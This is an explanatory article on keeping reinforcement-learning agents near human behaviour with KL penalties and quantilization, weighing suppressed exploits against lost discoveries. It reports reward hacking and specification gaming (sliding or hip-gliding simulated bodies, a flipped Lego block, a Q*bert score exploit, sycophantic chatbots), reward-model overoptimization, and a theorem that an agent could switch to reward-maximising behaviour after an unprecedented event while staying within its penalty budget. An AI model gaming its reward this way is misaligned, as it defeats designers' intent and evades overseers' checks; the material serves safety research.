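# Keeping learned agents close to human behaviour: fewer exploits, less superhuman novelty

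## Human priors, exploits and discoveries

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Designers often add a human prior, or anchor, which keeps the agent close to the way people behave. It may come from recordings of human movement, archives of human games or a model of human writing. An anchor can stop an agent from exploiting a badly chosen reward, or from settling into habits that no human partner understands. It may also keep the agent away from good strategies that people never found, which matters most when designers hope the agent will outperform people.

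### Agents, policies and proxy rewards

A designer wants a simulated human figure, made of rigid limbs with motors at the joints, to travel well on foot, and so rewards it for forward speed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most reinforcement learning follows, in which the agent observes the state of its environment, applies an action, then observes the next state and a reward, which is a single number. For the figure, the state is the position and motion of every limb, the action is a set of forces at the joints, and the reward is its forward speed at that moment. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The first policy is close to random, so the figure collapses. Training then raises the probability of actions that came before higher reward.

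Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as choosing the policy π with the largest expected sum of rewards:

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, $R$ is the reward function, and the expectation is over everything the policy and the environment might do up to time $T$. Nothing in the expression refers to walking, so the best policy will slide if sliding gives a larger sum.

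Forward speed is therefore a proxy reward, the number that the computer calculates in training, which may differ from what the designer wants. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually picture some ordinary range of behaviour and choose a reward that captures their aim within it. A traffic engineer might use average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, because the two go together when ordinary people drive. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a "base policy" visits, and say reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. For the figure, the base policy could be a model of people walking and jogging. Speed and good gait are correlated among these people, since stumbling slows a person down. But nobody in the recordings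 travels on one hip, so the correlation gives no information about the true reward of a hip-slide.

Choosing a proxy more carefully helps but rarely removes the problem. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. This condition is so strict that hardly any useful proxy meets it across all possible policies.

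For tasks with several agents, designers often use self-play, in which an agent trains against or alongside copies of itself. Two copies of the figure could race for a reward, and winning would get harder as both improved. Self-play does not require human examples, and training without them is called training from scratch. Behavioural cloning takes the opposite approach and trains a network to predict what a person did next in recorded situations. A network trained on recordings of people walking would walk tolerably, but its training would not favour walking better than they did.

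Neither imitation nor self-play is satisfactory alone. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) write that imitators play worse than the experts they copy in games that need planning, and that self-play agents are strong but hard for people to understand or coordinate with. Their example is a self-driving car at a four-way stop. Several rules for who goes first would work equally well if everyone followed them, so the car needs to follow the convention that human drivers already use.

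### Telling an exploit from a discovery

An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but fails the designers' purpose, whereas a discovery serves that purpose in a way people had not found.

Simulated bodies have produced many exploits. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, recount how Karl Sims bred virtual creatures in 1994 by selecting for average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. This was artificial evolution, where high scorers leave offspring, but the score exerts much the same pressure as in learning. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI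 Finds A Way*, describe a humanoid that glides along on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, after researchers had removed the rule that normally ends a trial when the torso drops too low.

The same behaviour can be labelled a valid solution or an exploit. Lehman's collection also includes a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers wanted many gaits, sorted by how much each foot touched the ground, so that a damaged robot could switch to one that still worked. They had assumed that a gait with no foot contact was impossible. Lehman and colleagues list the elbow walk under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", but Dharna and colleagues, in a sequel that shares two authors with the earlier collection, call it an exploit. Both labels are defensible, since the gait is useful to the owner of a robot with six broken feet but is a failure if the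 designer wanted ordinary walking.

Suppose the running figure learns a bounding stride that no athlete uses and that is much faster than sprinting. The stride is a discovery if the designer wants speed and the simulator has friction and joint strength about right, but it is an exploit if the simulator gives the feet too much grip. The score and the video are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the friction settings.

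Krakovna and colleagues put such cases on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to distinguish them. An agent's ingenuity can produce something like Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled experts, if the specification is correct, or something like their Lego example if it is faulty. In that example, the task was to stack a red block on a blue one, but the reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent turned the block over. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty for overseers in *MONA*, which proposes restricting agents to plans that an overseer can follow. A strategy that people can't understand may be good and new, or it may be bad and arise in an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. People cannot be relied on to notice such a case or to decide which kind it is.

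Whether a new behaviour is an exploit or a discovery therefore depends on how accurately the reward scores that behaviour. A reward that scores every recorded stride correctly can still score the bounding stride wrongly, and a crude reward can score it correctly by luck.

### The argument for a tradeoff

Designers keep agents close to human behaviour in four main ways. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) between the trained policy and a reference policy, usually one that imitates people. Imitation trains the policy only on human records. A naturalness prior adds a reward or constraint that favours movement resembling recorded human examples. Designers can also start from human games, training a network to predict human moves and then improving it through self-play. These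 methods can be combined. The driving agents in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) learn by self-play under a KL penalty whose reference policy was trained to imitate human drivers.

Researchers who study these methods accept that they may limit what agents can achieve. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent near a familiar policy limits the upside of reinforcement learning because it gives up optimal policies. Farquhar and colleagues say their own method trades off an agent's capacity for "novel excellence" against the strength of the evidence that its actions do good.

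1. Exploits are behaviours that people rarely show.
2. Anchoring makes behaviours that people rarely show rarer still.
3. Superhuman strategies are also behaviours that people rarely show.
4. Anchoring cannot tell exploits and superhuman strategies apart.

Therefore, suppressing exploits by anchoring costs discoveries.

The reason to believe premise 1 comes from Laidlaw and colleagues. Designers check a reward against ordinary behaviour, so its remaining faults mostly involve unusual behaviour. But people exploit rewards too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the marks. Chatbots that learn from human ratings tend to agree with what the user already believes, and people often flatter each other, so an anchor built from human conversation would leave that exploit largely in place. The premise would be doubtful if many of the known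 exploits of a reward that designers actually use turned out to be things that people commonly do.

Premise 2 nearly describes how a KL penalty works. Cohen and colleagues point out that the penalty becomes large when the trained policy often does something the reference policy makes very unlikely. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, say the same of outputs that a language model rarely produced before training, "such as a newly discovered exploit". The weak point is the assumption that the reference policy matches people. A model that imitates people has not seen them in every situation, and in a new one it may give real probability to simple actions that they would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can then exploit that probability. The order of the two distributions also matters. Cohen and colleagues discuss KL(trained policy‖reference policy),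 whereas the driving agents train under KL(reference policy‖trained policy), which mainly penalizes dropping what people do and penalizes adding something they don't do much less heavily.

Dharna and colleagues note that two programs for the board game Diplomacy found strategies that experts thought surprising and unusually risky, even though both had learned from a good deal of human play. This shows that anchored agents can still make discoveries, but only a comparison between training runs with and without the anchor could show whether they make as many as they would without it. The anchored agents might even make more. In the dungeon game NetHack, success is so rare that rewarding success alone gives an agent nothing to learn from. Human examples that take an agent past the first rooms could make novel play more common, because an agent that never reaches the later rooms will discover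 nothing in them.

Premise 3 is probably the loosest of the four, although it looks almost true by definition. An agent can beat people by doing what they do with fewer mistakes. The running figure might outpace every sprinter with an ordinary stride, repeated without fatigue or error, and an anchor would barely affect it. Novelty also depends on the scale at which it is judged. A plan can be new as a whole even if people do each of its steps every day, and a penalty that compares policies one action at a time may penalise such a plan very little. An agent clearly stronger than people would count against the premise if a model of human play still rated most of its choices as likely. The premise would survive, however, if the agent's advantage disappeared once its few unlikely choices were removed.

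Taken literally, premise 4 is true of a plain KL penalty, because two behaviours with the same proxy reward and the same probability under the reference policy get the same penalised score. Evidence against the premise would have to show that exploits and discoveries tend to differ in reward or probability, or that designers can apply the penalty more selectively. Exploits and discoveries may differ in probability, since a model of expert play might give some probability to a sound new move that resembles good moves in other positions, and almost none to a blunder that happens to fool the scoring. To block exploits while letting useful changes through, Zhao and colleagues apply a penalty only to a language model's behaviour under its default prompt, and run reinforcement learning under a different one. Success would only partly weaken premise 4, since a model that solves more programming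 problems in familiar ways has improved without discovering anything.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't establish how much superhuman novelty is lost. A mild penalty for departing from human behaviour removes only departures that gain the agent little, and exploits can gain a great deal. Lehman and colleagues describe one in the Atari game Q*bert that raised the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. A penalty large enough to outweigh a gain of that size could easily outweigh the gain from a modest discovery too.

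The benefit of an anchor to human behaviour also depends on how accurate the reward is. In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the reward is exactly right and the anchor has no errors to protect against, although it may still make a program easier for people to follow. In open conversation, nobody can write down the right reward, so the protection is worth much more. The bounding figure falls between these cases, and its designer would need to know how far to trust the simulator's model of friction before deciding how closely the figure should match human running.

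## How a KL penalty holds an agent near human behaviour

Under a KL penalty, an agent can still do things that people almost never do, but it loses reward for doing them. The size of the penalty depends on how unlikely the behaviour is under the reference policy and on a coefficient, β, that the designer chooses. A short formula combines the two and shows when the agent will depart from human behaviour.

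### Measuring the gap between two policies

Imagine a junction where human drivers wait 90% of the time and go 10% of the time. The reference policy copies them exactly, while the trained policy waits half the time and goes half the time. KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for each behaviour $y$, then averages:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

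The average weights each action by its probability under the policy named first. With the trained policy first, the junction gives 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Going adds 0.80, because the trained policy goes five times as often as people do, and waiting subtracts 0.29. The total is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With the reference policy first, the junction gives 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

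### The best policy under the penalty

An agent trained under the penalty maximises its expected reward minus β times the divergence:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ can be a single action or something longer, such as a complete answer from a language model. β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts for each nat of divergence, so at β = 0.5 each nat subtracts half a unit.

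To find the best policy, treat every probability π(y) as an unknown and add a Lagrange multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Now solve for π(y), and gather everything that does not depend on $y$ into one constant, $Z$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

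*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives this derivation and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the original policy. The tilt is easiest to see when comparing two behaviours, because $Z$ cancels. If $a$ earns more than $b$, the odds of $a$ over $b$ equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Halving β squares that multiplier.

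Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π* is the posterior. In their example, the reward for a sentence is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive. Suppose a language model writes one sentence 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the first has a 50% chance of being inoffensive while the second is certain to be. At β = 1, the optimal policy writes them 43% and 57% of the time, the same shares they would have of the original model's inoffensive output.

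This reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring sentence, and Korbak and colleagues point out that nobody wants a language model that writes only one sentence, even if the reward is perfect. But few rewards are calibrated log-probabilities like the one in the example. A proxy reward that overrates an exploit is false evidence, which Bayes' rule cannot correct. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

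The formula describes the best of all possible policies, but a real network may be unable to represent it. In that case, training can only aim for the best policy the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a small β can be dangerous here. For example, one policy might succeed 99% of the time at a divergence of 8 nats, and another 95% of the time at 1 nat. The first has 0.04 more expected reward and 7 more nats of divergence, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.006. But it may have lost nearly all the reference policy's ways of succeeding. The exact optimum would have kept equally rewarded solutions in their original proportions, including any discoveries among them.

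### An exploit and a discovery with the same reward

Consider an agent with three possible behaviours. The ordinary one has reference probability 0.9998 and reward 1. An exploit and a discovery each have reference probability 0.0001 and reward 6. The formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Ordinary | Exploit | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 97.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
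| 0.5 | 18.5% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.8% | 49.1% | 49.1% |

The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. Each rare behaviour earns 5 more than the ordinary one, so at β = 1 its odds relative to the ordinary behaviour rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148. It is still rare, because it began at one in ten thousand. At β = 0.4 the factor is about 268,000. The agent spends half its time on the rare pair when β is near 0.59, and a designer who didn't know the rewards in advance could easily choose a β on the wrong side of that value.

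The exploit and the discovery have equal probabilities in every row, and no choice of β gets the discovery without the exploit. Whether a weaker penalty helps therefore depends on their true values. Suppose the proxy reward matches the true value of the ordinary behaviour and the discovery, and the exploit's true value is $h$. If each rare behaviour has probability $s$, the average true value is 1 + s(4 + h). Lowering β raises $s$, which increases this average if $h$ is above −4 and decreases it if $h$ is below −4.

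A better reference policy could favour the discovery over the exploit. If it gave the discovery probability 0.001 and the exploit 0.00001, the discovery would stay 100 times as likely as the exploit at every penalty weight β, because their rewards are equal.

Strong penalties have a similar effect in language-model training. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks the divergence between a trained model and its reference, and finds that an extreme penalty, such as β = 1.0, suppresses both harmful degradation and useful exploration. The value 1.0 means little outside that setup, because doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged.

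### What rare behaviour costs

If an agent always takes one action, and the reference policy takes it with probability $p$, the KL divergence has a single term, ln(1/p). In the example, always choosing the discovery therefore gives a divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. At β = 1 the penalty is 9.2 units of reward, more than the gain of 5. At β = 0.4 the penalty is 3.7. The agent still chooses the discovery 1.4% of the time at β = 1 because the first small increases in its probability add little to the penalty.

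The KL divergence is the same for a group of behaviours with total reference probability $p$, provided the agent keeps them in their original proportions. Making a behaviour ten times rarer adds only 2.3 nats, so the divergence is 13.8 nats for one-in-a-million behaviour and 20.7 for one-in-a-billion behaviour. Rarity alone is therefore weak protection against an exploit with an enormous reward (see "Where the penalty stops exploits and where it fails").

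If the reference policy gives a behaviour zero probability, no reward can raise it, because the formula multiplies that zero by exp(r/β). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that neural language models normally give every token, or piece of text, some probability, although a long sequence of tokens may have an extremely small one. The formula also assumes that training can find every behaviour worth finding. An agent that learns from its own attempts would need about a billion of them, on average, to produce a one-in-a-billion behaviour once, so it may never find that behaviour even if the reward would outweigh the penalty.

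A reference policy can also assign near-zero probability to some actions because its distribution is too narrow. Policies for robot joints often give a bell curve over possible actions. If the trained policy keeps the same spread σ but moves the centre by a distance d, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). Moving the centre by 5 units gives a divergence of half a nat when the spread is 5, and 50 nats when the spread is 0.5. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing the centre of a reference policy at a level that earned 60% of the best possible performance and then shrinking its spread. As the spread approached zero, the KL term exploded and the agent learned slowly or not at all. Although the reference was no worse at the task than before, its narrow spread no longer left the agent room to improve on it.

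### Swapping the two policies

Everything so far has used KL(trained policy‖reference policy), which averages over what the trained policy does. *ARMOR* points out that this direction does not penalise a policy for missing valid parts of the reference. An agent could drop half of what people do and incur a penalty of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if the remaining half kept its proportions.

KL(reference policy‖trained policy) averages over what people do. It becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to anything the reference policy might do. New behaviour is not penalised directly, even when its reference probability is zero. The penalty comes only from taking probability away from familiar behaviour. Apart from a constant, this direction of the KL equals the behavioural cloning loss from training the policy to predict samples drawn from the reference, so adding this penalty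 to the reward adds some imitation.

The best policy changes too. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it for this direction:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The number λ is larger than every reward and is set so that the probabilities sum to one. In the three-behaviour example at β = 1, the probability of ordinary behaviour falls to 20%, and the exploit and the discovery rise to 40% each. With the KL penalty in the other direction, they had 1.4% each at the same β. Keeping them at 1.4% in this direction would require a β of about 4.9.

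With a very weak penalty, the comparison reverses for ordinary behaviour. At β = 0.1, ordinary behaviour keeps a probability of about 2% under KL(reference policy‖trained policy), but only about one part in 10¹⁸ under KL(trained policy‖reference policy). Because the first direction preserves human habits but is poor at preventing exploits, a designer worried about a faulty reward would usually want the second.

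Papers use "forward" and "reverse" inconsistently, so the order of the two arguments is the only safe way to tell which direction of KL is meant. *ARMOR* and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* use "forward" for KL(reference policy‖trained policy). Korbak and colleagues apply the two words to the divergence between the trained policy and the tilted optimum π*, not to the penalty. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls KL(reference policy‖trained policy) "zero-forcing", a term that usually describes the other direction, where a zero in the reference forces a zero in the trained policy.

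### Single steps and whole episodes

The total divergence over an episode, such as a game or a walk, is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. If an agent departs from its reference policy by 0.01 nats at every step, the difference is hard to notice at any one step, but over 1,000 steps it adds up to 10 nats. That is enough for the agent to always produce episodes from a set that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 attempts.

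*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses a KL penalty in training language models to reason. It shows that a model which corrupts a constant fraction of its written reasoning to reach a rewarded answer incurs a penalty that grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The penalty for a single decisive departure does not grow with length. One action with reference probability 0.001, followed by ordinary play, adds 6.9 nats whether the episode lasts ten steps or a thousand, and a designer who looks only at the average per step in the longer episode will see 0.007 nats.

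The sum also makes the penalty on a new plan of familiar steps depend on how likely the reference policy is to take each step. Twenty steps that the policy would each take 95% of the time add up to a penalty of about 1 nat. If it would take each step only half the time, the penalty is 13.9 nats, about the same as for a single one-in-a-million action.

Designers therefore need to say whether β multiplies the sum or the average. In a 200-move game with a reward of 1 for winning, an agent that departs from human play by 0.1 nats per move, with β = 0.01, incurs a penalty of 0.2 if β multiplies the sum and 0.001 if it multiplies the average. The larger penalty could stop the agent from adopting a style that wins 10% more often, which the smaller one would be very unlikely to do.

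The formula for the optimum also applies to single steps, but the exponent must then contain the action's long-run value minus the penalties still to come. The immediate reward alone is not enough because the action also affects later rewards and penalties. Some game-playing programs apply the same idea during tree search, which the section on strong and human-like play describes.

### Sampling from the best of the reference

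Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed a different way to stay near a reference policy and named it quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the method. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by proxy reward, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under that policy. When $q = 1$, it imitates the reference policy. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches always choosing the highest-scoring action that the reference policy would ever take.

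Choosing from the top-scoring fraction q of human actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. So if harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. Suppose one human action in 10,000 causes 1,000 units of damage that the proxy reward misses, and the rest cause none. The expected harm is then 0.1 for imitation, at most 1 for choosing from the best tenth, and at most 10 for choosing from the best hundredth. Harm reaches these limits when every damaging action also scores well on the proxy, as exploits do.

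A KL penalty offers no such cap. In the three-behaviour example, quantilization with q = 0.01 gives the exploit and the discovery a 1% chance each. Raising their reward from 6 to 12 leaves those chances unchanged, because quantilization uses only the ranking of the scores. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the same increase raises the chance of each from 1.4% to 46%. Quantilization therefore has a clear advantage for a designer who trusts the order of the scores more than their size.

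The guarantee needs an assumption about the harm the proxy misses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the explicit reward and an unknown implicit reward. If the implicit reward is never positive and averages at least $-k$ over human demonstrations, a quantilizer's true performance is at most $k/q$ below its expected explicit reward.

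This guarantee fails if the proxy also misses large benefits. For example, half of ordinary actions might do 1,000 units of unrecorded good and the other half 1,000 units of unrecorded harm. These average to zero, so the human demonstrations look safe. But the best tenth by proxy reward might consist entirely of harmful actions, and a quantilizer would then lose 1,000 every time. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. This is a problem for anyone hoping to find discoveries whose value the proxy misses.

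Quantilization can also give weaker protection when decisions are repeated. Quantilizing ten choices separately at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference, so expected harm that depends on the whole sequence can grow by the same factor. MIRI lists repeated games among the method's weaknesses. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential choices, with an unknown cost whose expectation under the reference is bounded. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

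Carey also tried quantilization on three simple tasks with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the designer wanted it to travel and stay upright. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human attempts with the highest proxy reward. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of attempts also did much better than imitating all of them. Quantilization did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

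These quantilizers copied recorded human attempts, so the experiments provide little evidence about discoveries. The bound on expected harm is more informative. If the reference policy chooses a discovery one time in 10,000, a policy that chooses it half the time must make it 5,000 times as likely. A quantilizer that does this can guarantee only that expected harm will be no more than 5,000 times the human level. Whether that is acceptable depends on how close to zero the human level was.

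## Where the penalty stops exploits and where it fails

The argument for a tradeoff depends on the assumptions that exploits are things people rarely do and that an anchor makes agents less likely to do them. Many of the relevant measurements come from language models, whose rewards usually have to be learned. Developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers that score well. A reward model tends to be accurate on answers like those in its training data and may be badly wrong on others.

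### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked the true quality of a language model's answers as the model moved away from its reference policy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the small models' scores, the proxy reward, and checked the results with the large model's score, which they call the gold reward and which stands for true quality.

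They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Either way, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of KL(trained policy‖reference policy), these curves fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

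The constants differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality climbs at first and $b$ how soon it starts to fall, and $b$ is smaller for larger reward models. The gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which quality peaks on the best-of-n curve, and at about 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

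Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the language model directly on the preference pairs. The paper uses GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

Most of the 2022 runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, at several strengths, policies at the same divergence had the same gold reward whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves at each update, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained.

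Early stopping is still useful, because a designer who cannot measure true quality doesn't know where the peak is. But on this evidence, the penalty only selects a point on the curve. It does not favour the better of two policies that are equally far from the reference, so it cannot keep discoveries while dropping exploits.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much human feedback the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and derived a limit on the true gain. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with spread σ, and that the designer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. With a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the gain over the reference policy is at most

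$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The $K$ term applies even if the reward is perfect. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most 2σ, and 8 nats at most 4σ, so a tight anchor limits genuine improvement as well as exploitation.

The other term grows very slowly. With $p = 1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises it only from 7.1 to 13.3 nats. So 500 times as much human feedback justifies less than twice the divergence, and going further risks over-optimisation. When Aouad and colleagues varied $M$ over that range, the predicted square root of a logarithm accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. The fit was slightly worse when they made about a third of the labels wrong. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

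However, they only selected from, or reweighted, 8,192 answers per prompt that the reference policy had written, and did not train any policies. An exploit that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts would almost never be among those answers, whereas reinforcement learning can build up to it gradually.

### When a few errors are enormous

The size of a reward model's worst errors matters too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true value plus an error and examines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger under the reference policy. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of one larger than $x$ shrinks at least exponentially as $x$ grows, and heavy-tailed if that chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

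Suppose the reference policy's chance of an error above $x$ is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. An agent could copy the reference policy 99% of the time and give answers with errors above 1,000 the other 1%. This adds at least 10 to its average proxy reward, with a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers with errors above one million, one time in 100,000, it would still gain at least 10, but the divergence would be only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above $x$ were $e^{-x}$, which is light-tailed, either scheme would need about 10 nats. The light tail requires more divergence because each rare answer contributes roughly ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of producing an error that large. For errors above 1,000, ln(1/p) is 1,000 under the exponential but only about 21 under 1/x³.

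Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty then breaks down, because the constant $Z$ is infinite. If true value is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence has almost the same true value as the reference policy, so the designer would see the proxy reward climb without limit while true value barely changed. The anchor still keeps unusual behaviour rare, as premise 2 requires, but that rare behaviour supplies nearly all of the gain in reward.

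The result for light tails is more encouraging. If the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 answers from a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence, because the string is so improbable, but less than 0.03 of reward. This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

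If a reward model's errors were both light-tailed and independent of an answer's true quality, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent. For example, a reward model might make large errors only on answers of middling quality. Even if those errors averaged zero, a search for ever higher scores would eventually choose overrated middling answers over the best ones.

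Capping the reward removes heavy tails, but it can also remove incentives the designer wants. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose true reward, profit, is heavy-tailed. A cap removes the agent's incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. It would have the same effect on an agent meant to find rare, very valuable discoveries.

### When the reference policy is only a model of people

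A penalty can hold an agent close to its reference policy and still leave it far from people. Training an imitator makes KL(people‖imitator) small, and the penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but Cohen and colleagues point out that neither limits KL(agent‖people). If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.01 nats. KL(agent‖people) is nevertheless infinite for an agent that copies the imitator exactly, even though its KL(agent‖imitator) is zero.

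Their main theorem explains why an agent would find such gaps useful. It concerns an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that might have produced the human record and gives more weight to shorter ones. For any program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts whatever behaviour earns nearly the maximum reward. Because the event isn't in the record, both programs fit the record equally well, and the imitator gives the longer one less weight only because of its extra length.

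Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If the switch took 20 extra bits, the longer program would keep about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent could then wait for the event, adopt the reward-maximising behaviour and never exceed a penalty of 13.9 nats, the usual penalty for one-in-a-million behaviour. The 20 bits are illustrative, and the real number depends on how briefly one can describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. But "do whatever maximises this reward" is a short instruction, even if the resulting actions are intricate and nothing like what people do.

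More human data barely helps. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so a switch in behaviour triggered by such an event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

No computer can run the ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real language model. Mixtral, an open model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent then took over the teacher's lines, with Mixtral as its reference policy, and earned reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. A weak one became negligible once the agent found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one stopped the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore built the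 policy so that its total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token episode could not exceed a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats.

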